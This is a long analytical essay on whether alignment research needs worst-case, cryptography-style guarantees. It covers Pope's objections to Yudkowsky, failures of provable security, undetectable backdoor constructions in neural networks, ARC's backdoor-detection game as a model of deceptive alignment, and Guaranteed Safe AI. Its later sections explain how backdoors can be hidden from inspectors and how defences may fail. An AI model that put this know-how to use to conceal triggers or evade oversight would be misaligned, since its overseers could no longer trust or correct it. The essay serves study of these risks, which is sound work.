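In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be hard or valuable. He points to several oddities of machine learning. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm. Developers can train a model separately on several tasks, then add the resulting weight changes together to get one model that is good at those tasks. Doubling a model's size usually works without other adjustments, and larger models tend to be more robust. In security, by contrast, swapping two steps can ruin a protocol. For example, a salt, which is a random string added to a password, is nearly useless if it is added after hashing instead of before.

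These examples show that networks, unlike rockets and ciphers, tolerate careless changes. They are weaker evidence about how networks handle deliberate attacks, since the program in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example also tolerates random inputs practically forever.

Pope's other argument is stronger. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But he thinks an alignment technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that some users attack deployed models, as people did with ChatGPT, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he wants methods that avoid creating such an AI in the first place. He also does not think an AI must withstand every possible input to have good values. Torture or starvation might make any human act badly,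 and what matters is that people try to avoid such situations.

In the comments on *My Objections*, one reader replied that security is about systems that think back, and that in AI the thinking happens inside the system itself. Pope answered that the laws of training do not think back, even though a misaligned model would. The reader agreed, but described training as a search for a program that scores well on a given loss function and set of data. The reader thought most choices of loss function and data lead to misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when choosing them. The two now agreed that no adversary is present during training, but still disagreed about how many of those choices lead to misaligned AI. They could make progress on that only with evidence about what training produces.

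Yudkowsky did not answer the security argument there. He objected that Pope had criticized an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and asked Pope to address an item from his essay "A List of Lethalities" instead. Critics still object to Yudkowsky's style of argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that his book with Nate Soares relies on vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. That may be fair to the book, but the argument from search depends on there being a harmful state and a process strong enough to find it, not on an analogy with computers or rockets.

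A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) took a middle position. The post compares AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them and waits for a chance to collapse. The commenter thought developers could try to avoid creating such an opponent. They would then need very low failure rates rather than a defence against an adversary, because there would be no adversary unless a chance failure produced one. That failure would then be hard to correct. The commenter added that this assumes AI improves gradually, and would have been much less hopeful about a sudden jump.

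This seems the best reading of Pope's 99%. A 1% chance of creating a capable adversary is low for one model, but developers train many. If a hundred such models failed independently, the chance of at least one adversary would be 63%. Failures of the same technique would probably be related, so the true figure would lie between 1% and 63%. Pope is right that a technique doesn't lose effectiveness over time as a spam filter does, but 99% is still far from enough for a system that could do irreversible harm.

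### What each reason licenses

For each reason to assume the worst case, except the optimism of planners, Shlegeris suggests a different reply to the charge that the assumption is far-fetched. One reviewer complained that these replies were only things to say when challenged. But the replies involve different concessions, so they support different kinds of work.

| Reason | Reply to "that is far-fetched" | What it supports |
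|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against the developers | The action is odd, but a powerful process is selecting for it | A guarantee, or a design that avoids creating the adversary |
| Most of the space is bad | It is about as likely as claimed, so compare estimates | Better training, and evidence about how often it fails |
| Researchers want a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution would also cover milder cases | A hard test problem |
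| Effort should go where it matters most | Yes, but work on that case makes the biggest difference | A choice of project |
| Many small risks add up | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing | A long list of separate precautions |
| Planners are too optimistic | None given | More time and wider safety margins |

Only the danger from an adversary directly supports demanding a guarantee, because an adversary may use any gap. Even then, Garrabrant calls certainty that an AI is safe an impossibly high standard, and he would settle for a deep formal understanding like the one engineers have of steam engines. If most of the possibilities are bad, developers need strong evidence that their training avoids the bad ones, but each improvement still reduces the risk. Each improvement also helps when there are many small risks. A hundred independent scenarios with a 0.1% chance each create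 a total risk of about 9.5%, and preventing half of them cuts that to about 5%. Preventing half would not help against an attacker who can choose among the scenarios, because he would pick one that nobody had prevented.

Christiano's routine assumes the worst case mainly because he wants a general solution. Shlegeris gives two similar cases. Researchers look for alignment methods that would be competitive without global coordination, even though they don't believe coordination will be entirely absent. Some also assume that they have no tools for reading a network's internals, because they want an alternative to relying on such tools. Researchers adopt these assumptions to choose which problem to work on, and should drop them if they make the problem impossible. This often happens in machine learning, because no method can predict well in every conceivable world, so researchers have to decide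 which parts of the world to treat as hostile. Adopting a harsh assumption in order to find a general solution gives no evidence that the assumption is true, so researchers can't later cite the resulting failures as a sign that disaster is likely.

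## What the history of cryptography supports

Yudkowsky, Shlegeris and Christiano all borrow examples from cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret and authentic when an enemy is present. Its researchers assume a clever attacker and still produce systems that banks and governments trust, which makes it an attractive model for alignment. The argument from its history goes roughly like this:

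1. For centuries designers trusted a cipher because the attacks they knew of had failed, and enemies kept breaking such ciphers.
2. Security became dependable once researchers defined what an adversary can do and proved reductions, which show that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard.
3. Alignment faces a comparable adversary.
4. Alignment researchers should therefore start with definitions and proofs as well.

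None of the three puts it this strongly, but this is the version that would justify doing theory first.

### From broken ciphers to a definition

The early record fits the argument. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter of a message by an amount set by a repeating keyword, and people called it unbreakable for about three centuries. Charles Babbage broke it in the 1850s but did not publish his method. Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863. German forces kept using the Enigma machine through the Second World War while Allied codebreakers read much of its traffic. Users of both ciphers could honestly say they knew of no successful attack, but this was weak evidence of security because people who break ciphers often have good reasons to keep quiet.

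Designers also had no agreed definition of a secure cipher. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, describes two inadequate definitions. One requires that nobody can work out the secret key, even from many messages and their encrypted forms. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this requirement. The other requires that nobody can recover the whole message from its encrypted form, which a cipher can meet by scrambling only the second half of each message. People proved that their schemes met definitions like these, and attackers later broke the schemes.

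In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed semantic security. Roughly, whatever someone can work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could have worked out without it. An equivalent definition uses a guessing game:

1. A referee creates a pair of keys and gives the player the public one, which lets anyone encrypt.
2. The player chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee flips a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
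4. The player guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The system is secure if no player with realistic computing power succeeds noticeably more often. A full definition specifies values for the player's running time, the number of questions the player may ask, and the margin ε by which the success rate may exceed 1/2.

The game exposes a weakness that testers could easily miss if they only tried to recover whole messages. If a system always encrypts the same message in the same way, the player can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext they were given. RSA, the best-known public-key system, fails in its textbook form for this reason, although nobody knows how to recover an arbitrary message from it. Secure encryption therefore has to include fresh randomness each time.

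A reduction then connects the game to a hard problem. For example, a cipher might stretch a short key k into a long string G(k) and encrypt a message by flipping each bit where G(k) has a 1. The hard problem is telling G(k) from a truly random string, and the assumption is that nobody can do it. The key is secret in this version of the game, so the player sees only the encrypted message.

Suppose some player wins 60% of the time. Anyone can then use that player to test whether a string w came from G. They act as referee, flip a coin to choose one of the player's two messages, combine it with w, and check whether the player guesses correctly. If w is random, the encrypted message is random too and reveals nothing about the coin flip, so the player wins exactly half the time. If w came from G, the player wins 60% of the time. Repeating the test would distinguish the two cases, which contradicts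 the assumption.

This argument holds whatever method the player uses, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented. Goldreich thinks this is why cryptography needs rigour more than other sciences do. The adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for something the designer did not expect. The designer can therefore justify assumptions about the adversary's computing power, but not about its strategy.

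The dates fit the theory-first conclusion less well. Researchers published RSA about five years before Goldwasser and Micali's definition. Christiano's point that cryptographers began with informal stories also holds for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. According to *My research methodology*, researchers worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define such proofs, and cryptographers still go back to stories when they need a new definition. This is a good precedent for his work with failure stories. But cryptography is a poor precedent for finishing the theory before anyone builds. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) date the central role of proofs in cryptographic practice to the late 1990s, when web browsers already used encryption.

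### Security without a reduction

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has no reduction, meaning a proof that breaking it would require solving a problem believed to be hard. The US standards institute NIST invited designs in 1997, let cryptographers attack 15 candidates in public, and chose one in 2000. More than two decades later, the best published attacks that recover a key from the full cipher are only slightly faster than trying every key. People trust AES because it has withstood public attack, and they trust the standard hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint, for the same reason.

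Some hash functions have failed under public attack. Researchers found two files with the same fingerprint under MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, and under its successor, SHA-1, in 2017. Cryptanalysts had described a faster-than-expected attack on SHA-1 in 2005, so users had twelve years to replace it.

Even cryptographic systems with security proofs rely on failed attacks as evidence. Much of modern cryptography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. As Goldreich notes in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, researchers only conjecture that such functions exist. A proof about a larger system may assume that AES behaves like a random scrambling of its input. Confidence in the system then depends on that assumption, which thousands of people have tried to refute. Failed attacks are good evidence for AES, though they were poor evidence for Enigma,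 because their value as evidence depends on who was attacking, how hard they tried and whether they would have disclosed a success.

### How systems with proofs failed

Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have spent years criticizing security proofs, divide the work of proving a system secure into four parts, each of which has failed in practice: a description of the system, a definition of the adversary, the assumptions and the proof.

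OAEP is a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with a system such as RSA. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced it in 1994 with what looked like a proof of security against attackers who can submit altered messages and see how they decrypt. Shoup (2000), in *OAEP Reconsidered*, found a gap in the proof that had gone unnoticed since 1994 and showed that no standard reduction could fill it. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000), in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, soon gave a new proof from a stronger assumption, that an attacker cannot recover even a certain part of the input. For RSA this is equivalent to the usual assumption, so the new proof covered the most important use of OAEP. In 2001, James Manger attacked a version of RSA-OAEP using error messages and the time a decryption took to fail. No proof under the existing definition of security would have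 prevented this, because the definition did not cover attackers who can measure time.

OCB2, a method that encrypts messages and detects tampering, was published in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. Its security proof was flawed, and in 2018 and 2019 researchers showed how to forge messages and then how to read encrypted ones. The proof relied on a result about an internal component that holds only if the system uses the component in certain ways, and OCB2 did not always do so. The attacks did not depend on a weakness in the underlying block cipher, typically AES.

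SIKE was a candidate for protecting messages against future quantum computers and had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition. Its security depended on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem was hard. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that this assumption was false by recovering the key for SIKE's smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core. The reduction from that problem to the system therefore gave no protection. A year earlier, Koblitz and Menezes had listed successful attacks on two variants of the problem, while describing the original as better studied.

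Faulty descriptions are perhaps the most relevant to AI. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, which has two coordinates, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six digits. Yehuda Lindell published a proof for this procedure in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann pointed out that the six digits depend on only one coordinate of each point. An attacker who changed the other coordinate had a one-in-four chance of making both devices agree on a key of zero. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object, so it applied to a slightly different protocol, in which the attack would almost certainly have made the digits differ.

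Attacks on TLS, which secures web connections, have more than once exploited something a security proof left out or assumed away. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved TLS's method of encryption secure in a model that left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. A 2003 attack exploited the padding. Engineers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 other researchers proved the new version secure if a receiver never reveals why it rejected a message. A 2013 attack used tiny differences in timing to work out the reason. The 2018 version of TLS switched to another method, though researchers had already found an error in that method's original proof.

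Koblitz and Menezes also list ten major proofs with errors, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. By the dates in their list, the typical error went unnoticed for about seven years. Computer-checked proofs may shorten this delay, but they can still describe the wrong thing. Researchers had analysed one TLS 1.3 option by hand and with automated tools before Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on it in 2019.

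### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

The best-known dispute over what such proofs are worth began in 2004, when Koblitz and Menezes posted "Another Look at 'Provable Security'". They would keep proofs because, in their view, a proof rules out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest, and an obstacle in a proof may point to a real weakness. But they object to the word "proof" and prefer "argument", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and assume that only specialists could question it.

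Part of their case is quantitative. A reduction turns an attacker who takes time T and succeeds with probability ε into a method that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

T′ε / Tε′

and measures how much hardness the reduction loses. Suppose the best way to solve the hard problem takes 2^128 steps and the gap is 2^40. The theorem then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 steps, so a 128-bit assumption gives an 88-bit guarantee. On a billion machines that each take a billion steps a second, 2^128 steps would last about 11 trillion years, and 2^88 steps about ten years.

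A loose proof doesn't mean a faster attack exists. Full Domain Hash is one of the simplest ways to sign a digital message, and in its original proof the loss grows with the number of hashes an attacker computes. Attackers can compute hashes on their own machines, so 2^40 hashes is a modest number. For the RSA version, Jean-Sébastien Coron later cut the loss to roughly the number of signatures the attacker obtains from the signer. If that is 2^20, about a million, his proof raises the guarantee from 88 bits to 108 without changing the signature scheme.

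Asymptotic results can hide much larger losses. One theorem concerns a generator that produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number. It gives a limit on how many bits can safely be taken at each step as the numbers grow. Some people read it as allowing nine bits per step for a number 768 bits long. When Koblitz and Menezes put actual values into the best available bounds, one of them guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, which rules out no possible attack. Anyone who hopes for asymptotic guarantees about AI training, as Resolution does, would need to check what they imply at the size of a real training run.

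Goldreich's reply is scathing about the critics, but it contains a serious argument. He thinks they focus on the wrong thing, because the change in the early 1980s was more in what cryptographers proved than in their use of proofs. Researchers first defined the security they wanted, usually by comparison with an imaginary ideal system, and only then built something to meet the definition. If attackers break a scheme that provably meets a bad definition, the definition is to blame. Errors in proofs are regrettable, but in his view the remedy is more careful proofs. He claims that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often, though he gives no count. Koblitz and Menezes don't compare the two failure rates either.

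Goldreich's best example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a sceptic that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Intuition suggests that this is impossible for hard claims, and when researchers first defined such proofs, they did not know whether any interesting ones existed. They then showed that these proofs exist if one-way functions do. Goldreich argues that people should use their intuition to judge simple claims, such as the familiar assumption that one-way functions exist, rather than the strange conclusions that follow from them.

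The two sides also disagree about contrived counterexamples. Many proofs assume that a hash function gives completely random answers, an idealization called the random oracle model. Theorists have constructed systems that are secure in this model but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes point out that every such system is artificial, and conclude after more than two decades that the model has done little harm. Goldreich thinks an artificial counterexample often shows a conceptual problem more clearly than a realistic one, and he wants to abolish the model. Christiano is having much the same argument with people who object that no real network will simulate atoms.

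On this point the practical record favours Koblitz and Menezes. One signature scheme designed to avoid random oracles turned out to be highly vulnerable to a different attack. Suppose Alice signs her lottery number and wins. Bob then constructs a key under which her signature appears to be his, and claims the prize. The standard definition of a secure signature does not rule out this attack, because it dates from 1984, before anyone had such uses in mind. In 2015 someone found an attack of this type on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, and the protocol was fixed before launch.

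SIKE also counts against Goldreich's claim that it is unsound to doubt an assumption because related ones have failed, since the attacks on related problems would have been a useful warning. But a single case is weak evidence for a rule. SIKE's failure also fits his preference for simple assumptions, because the attack used extra information that SIKE revealed about its secret.

### Whether a trained network is like a cipher

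The analogy to cryptography works best when there is a real attacker, whether a user or a misaligned model. It is weak for predicting which model training will produce because, as Shlegeris argued, gradient descent is not trying to hurt anyone.

It weakens further when the "system" is a neural network. A cryptographer writes down every step of a cipher, often choosing steps that make a proof easier, but nobody chooses a network's weights that way. A proof about a simplified network would face the Bluetooth problem on a much larger scale. Goldreich complains that his opponents treat a proof about one system as grounds for confidence in a similar one because the difference looks unimportant. Anyone who applies a result about idealized training to real training has to answer the same complaint.

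Cryptographers can also define a break precisely. In the guessing game, it is a success rate that exceeds 1/2 by more than a stated margin. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and the obvious substitutes resemble Goldreich's bad examples. If the rule were that a model must never produce text that a trained filter marks as harmful, a model could comply while spreading dangerous instructions over twenty harmless-looking answers. Requiring approval from people who watch a video of the result is no better, because the cameras could be tampered with, as in Christiano's first example.

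Even experienced researchers can choose a definition that rules nothing out. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, a 2010 blog post, describes one whose formula was meant to express that his operating system leaked no information. The post's author proved at the board that the formula was true of every function, so proving it for the operating system would not show that the system was secure. The researcher was unembarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) found a surprising amount of uncertainty about the right definitions even for ordinary cryptographic tasks.

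Another difference is that cryptography gives the defender an enormous advantage. Someone with the key can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second, while an attacker without it may need longer than the age of the universe. Nobody has found a comparable advantage for people overseeing an AI more capable than they are, and cryptographic tools may even work against them by hiding a backdoor in a network. Overseers have some advantages that codemakers lack, since they can read the model's weights, copy it and rerun it on any input. But nobody has yet proved that these advantages provide security against a model that reasons better than its overseers.

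The adversary in a security definition also acts through a narrow channel, such as asking for certain messages to be encrypted. Real attackers can measure the power use, timing and radiation of a device such as a smart card. Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to model all of this formally, and recommend practical countermeasures chosen case by case. An AI agent that browses the web, writes code and talks to people has far more channels than a smart card. If Koblitz and Menezes are right about smart cards, a complete adversary model for such an agent seems a long way off.

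Some theorists answer that missing definitions are a reason to work on theory. Christiano feels there is a precise problem underneath the vague one, and notes that academics tend to pick problems because they are tractable.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who set out a learning-theoretic research agenda for alignment in 2018, has gone further towards definitions. She wants to define mathematically what an agent is and what it means for one to pursue a person's goals, and then prove theorems about agents that learn. A typical result is a regret bound, a limit on how much worse a learner does than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Most such bounds assume either that the learner can start afresh after each attempt or that it can recover from any mistake. In a 2019 paper on "delegative reinforcement learning", Kosoy dropped both assumptions. Her learner can hand a decision to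 an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake and has some chance of choosing the best action. She proved that this learner does nearly as well as a fully informed agent while delegating only occasionally.

This exactly defines one kind of harm, irreversible loss, so the claim that nobody can formalize harm is too strong. But her theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and it assumes that the reward measures what matters and that the adviser avoids every trap. A human adviser whom a capable AI could deceive would not meet that last condition. Her work shows that theorists can make progress on definitions, but it doesn't yet provide anything like semantic security for a large language model.

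### The version of the argument that survives

The history of cryptography suggests that alignment researchers should state early what counts as a failure and what the attacker can do, even if they expect to revise the statement. It also suggests that they should make safety depend on a few simple claims that outsiders can try to refute. It does not support the stronger claims that they should finish their theory before anyone builds, or that only a reduction can justify trust. Cryptographers had working public-key systems before they had good definitions, and trust in their most widely used cipher still depends on the failure of attempts to break it.

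Teams that work mainly by experiment can follow this advice too. A company that tests a model against attackers could state how much time, access and computing power they had, pay those who succeed, and publish the results. Its evidence would then be closer to that for AES, at least for attacks by users. Outside attackers are a poor substitute for a model that hides its aims, because nobody can arrange for thousands of people to attack as a more capable mind would.

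Theorists should expect errors in their proofs. Proofs by leading cryptographers have stood for seven years before someone found the mistake, so a proof about AI that a handful of people have read deserves only modest confidence. Testers could still use it to identify assumptions to attack.

Cryptographers could also replace what failed. Few people depended on SIKE when it was broken, and when TLS had flaws, users could install a new version. Researchers who think an alignment failure could be permanent see this difference as a reason to do more theory beforehand, and they may be right. But cryptography is a poor precedent for their argument, because its theorists learned which definitions were adequate partly by watching attackers get around earlier ones.

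## Whether guarantees are attainable for trained networks

Suppose a company wants a proof that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. It may be unable to express "harmful" as a formula. It may have a formula but be unable to check a large network against it in a realistic time. Or it may complete a proof that covers too little, or depends on assumptions too doubtful, to change anyone's confidence much. Most exact results so far are about checking networks against a formula, and they depend heavily on their assumptions.

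### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs prepared with a secret key. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. With its key, the firm can get any application approved by slightly changing a detail such as the amount requested.

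The simpler construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a small program that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the model's answer. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help either. But someone who reads the code may notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

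The other construction survives a reading of the code, but it covers much simpler networks. One of them has a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training only adjusts how the network combines these cosines. An honest trainer draws g from a bell curve. The dishonest one draws it from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret key k built in, so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half for every unit. Adding k to the input then shifts every angle by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every cosine and reverses the decision.

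Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. An inspector with all the weights, training data and random numbers therefore still could not detect the backdoor. The trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheated only in drawing the random numbers.

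This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify finished networks. Suppose a fast test passes a network only if no small change to an input can alter the network's answer. The test must reject a backdoored network, because the key holder can alter its answer to any input with a small change. If the test passed honest networks, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So it must reject honest networks too, even perfectly robust ones.

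The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary training because it concerns a trainer who cheats, and it gives no estimate of how often honest training would produce anything similar. Developers of modern networks also go on to train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their well-hidden backdoors would survive that. They call the result a proof of concept. Their backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training, because anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but resists change. The rebuilt network's weights are redundant enough that altering any one of them has no effect, so gradient descent never changes the network.

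A client can also avoid some backdoors without detecting them, by supplying the random numbers for training and demanding a proof that the firm followed the training algorithm. Producing that proof takes far more work than the training itself, and the method is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the firm to decide how to train the model.

### ARC's backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job. The defender receives a model and one particular input, and only has to say whether that input triggers a backdoor. They defined success with a game:

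1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

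The game is meant to represent deceptive alignment. In it, f is the cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* misbehaves.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already behaved oddly there and make f* by removing the oddity. The defender would then do no better than guessing.

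With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability close to 1 only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

The defender's winning strategy is to trust the given function everywhere except on the suspect input. The defender uses it to label a random sample, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. A modest sample will probably miss the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The chance of losing is provably at most about 15dε. For a class with d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion,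 this is 0.0015%. If d is a billion, the bound is above 100% and provides no guarantee.

In general, this strategy takes exponential time, so it is only a theoretical possibility, but it can run fast for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples.

Decision trees have a quicker defence that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A leaf that takes k checks to reach receives a fraction 2^−k of random inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after a checks in f and b checks in f*. At least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs follow both paths, and the two trees disagree on all of them. So 2^−(a+b) is at most ε, and a tiny ε means that at least one of the paths is long. But random inputs rarely follow long paths. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million needs 30 or more checks. A defender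 who sees an input need that many checks should therefore suspect f*.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because the defender examines how the function computed its answer instead of trying it on other inputs. They hope a similar method could spot the part of a deceptive model that detects whether the model is in training. They are less keen on defences that rely on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

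Simple mechanistic defences are easy to evade. Thomas Read found a logical formula and an altered version of it that disagree on exactly one input. When the altered formula's input is random, each of its gates receives every possible pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so a defender looking for a gate in an unusual state would find nothing.

### Obfuscation and the training record

The defender loses when the class contains all Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, up to a reasonable size. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing its behaviour, and if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. Cryptographers constructed it from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

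The attacker makes f by scrambling a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a key K. To make f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the output there. The attacker then adds a wrong output for the trigger and scrambles the result.

The defender can't tell f from f* because neither can be distinguished from a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct output at the trigger written in. This program behaves exactly like f, so nobody can distinguish the two after scrambling. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit. Telling which bit is correct would require learning the output at the trigger from the punctured key, which the key is designed to make impossible. A fast defender therefore wins barely more than half the time.

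Neural networks can imitate logic gates, so if these assumptions hold, no fast method of analysing finished weights can work for every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, which could still hide deception.

Their proof also suggests a possible defense. Someone who had the original key K could compute the right answer for the suspect input and compare it with the model's. Developers may have something similar to this key, because they can watch the whole training process.

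In an overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers proposes a way around obfuscation. Developers would record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, then pass it as advice to a program that estimates how often the model would do something catastrophic. The estimator would receive every fact the model learned, so a plan that relied on chemistry unknown to humans would still raise the estimate.

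The researcher illustrates such advice with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the network completely. But recreating the network from these would take as long as training did, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster.

Nobody has shown that ARC's approach can provide guarantees for trained networks. The researcher describes many of the ideas as half-baked and admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has made more progress on estimators for networks with random weights, but trained networks have a lot of structure that random ones lack.

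The plan also requires that the model was trained honestly. In the cosine construction, the backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer hands over the complete training record, including the random numbers. A company worried about what its own model has learned can reasonably assume that nobody rigged those numbers, but a customer who buys the finished model can't.

### Certificates for image classifiers

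Image classifiers are a good test case because the property is easy to state: no change to the image below a certain size alters the label. Randomized smoothing can guarantee this for a new classifier built from the original, without inspecting the original. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it hardly changes how often each label appears, whatever the original classifier does. Goldwasser and colleagues use a version of this method to disable backdoors that they can't detect.

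The size of the guarantee follows from a formula that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. Suppose there are two labels, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes. Then no change shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is about 1.16.

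A change of length 1.16 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly across them, each number moves by 0.003, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. A change of the same length could instead switch one number from 0 to 1, but not two. Developers also estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence.

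More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that lies outside the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover a rotated object or one seen in different light, unless the change in the pixels is tiny. It doesn't ensure that the original label was correct, either.

People can state and check this property, but the proof is still too weak for many purposes. For a chatbot, even stating the property would be a problem, since adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but may reverse its meaning.

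### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proposal for guarantees about much larger systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask developers to supply three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

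The network can remain a black box because the verifier may check its outputs one at a time, which avoids some of the problems caused by obfuscation. For example, a program that comes with a proof of correctness may be easy to check even if nobody understands the network that wrote it.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify high confidence. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

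"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. A verifier at level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and one at level 10 produces a proof short enough for people to read. The paper calls for at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the possible behaviour remains untested.

Their examples vary greatly in difficulty. In one, an AI translates code between programming languages. The specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lack certain security flaws. The world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, a household robot must clean, fetch things and ensure that no human comes to harm. Its designers would first have to define harm. Requiring only that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful would bring back the problem of ELK, because someone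 would have to find out what the AI believes.

Nobody can predict people's behaviour exactly, so the proposal is to list a range of things they might do and verify that the AI's actions are safe for all of them. This is sound if the range is wide enough, but the wider it is, the fewer useful actions will pass verification.

Even a correct proof may be weak over long periods. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least

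(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000 steps. Many of the tasks people worry about most are long.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This last reply is the weakest, because finding one route that works takes a less complete model than ruling out every harmful side effect, as a guarantee must.

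### Dickson's objections and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques.

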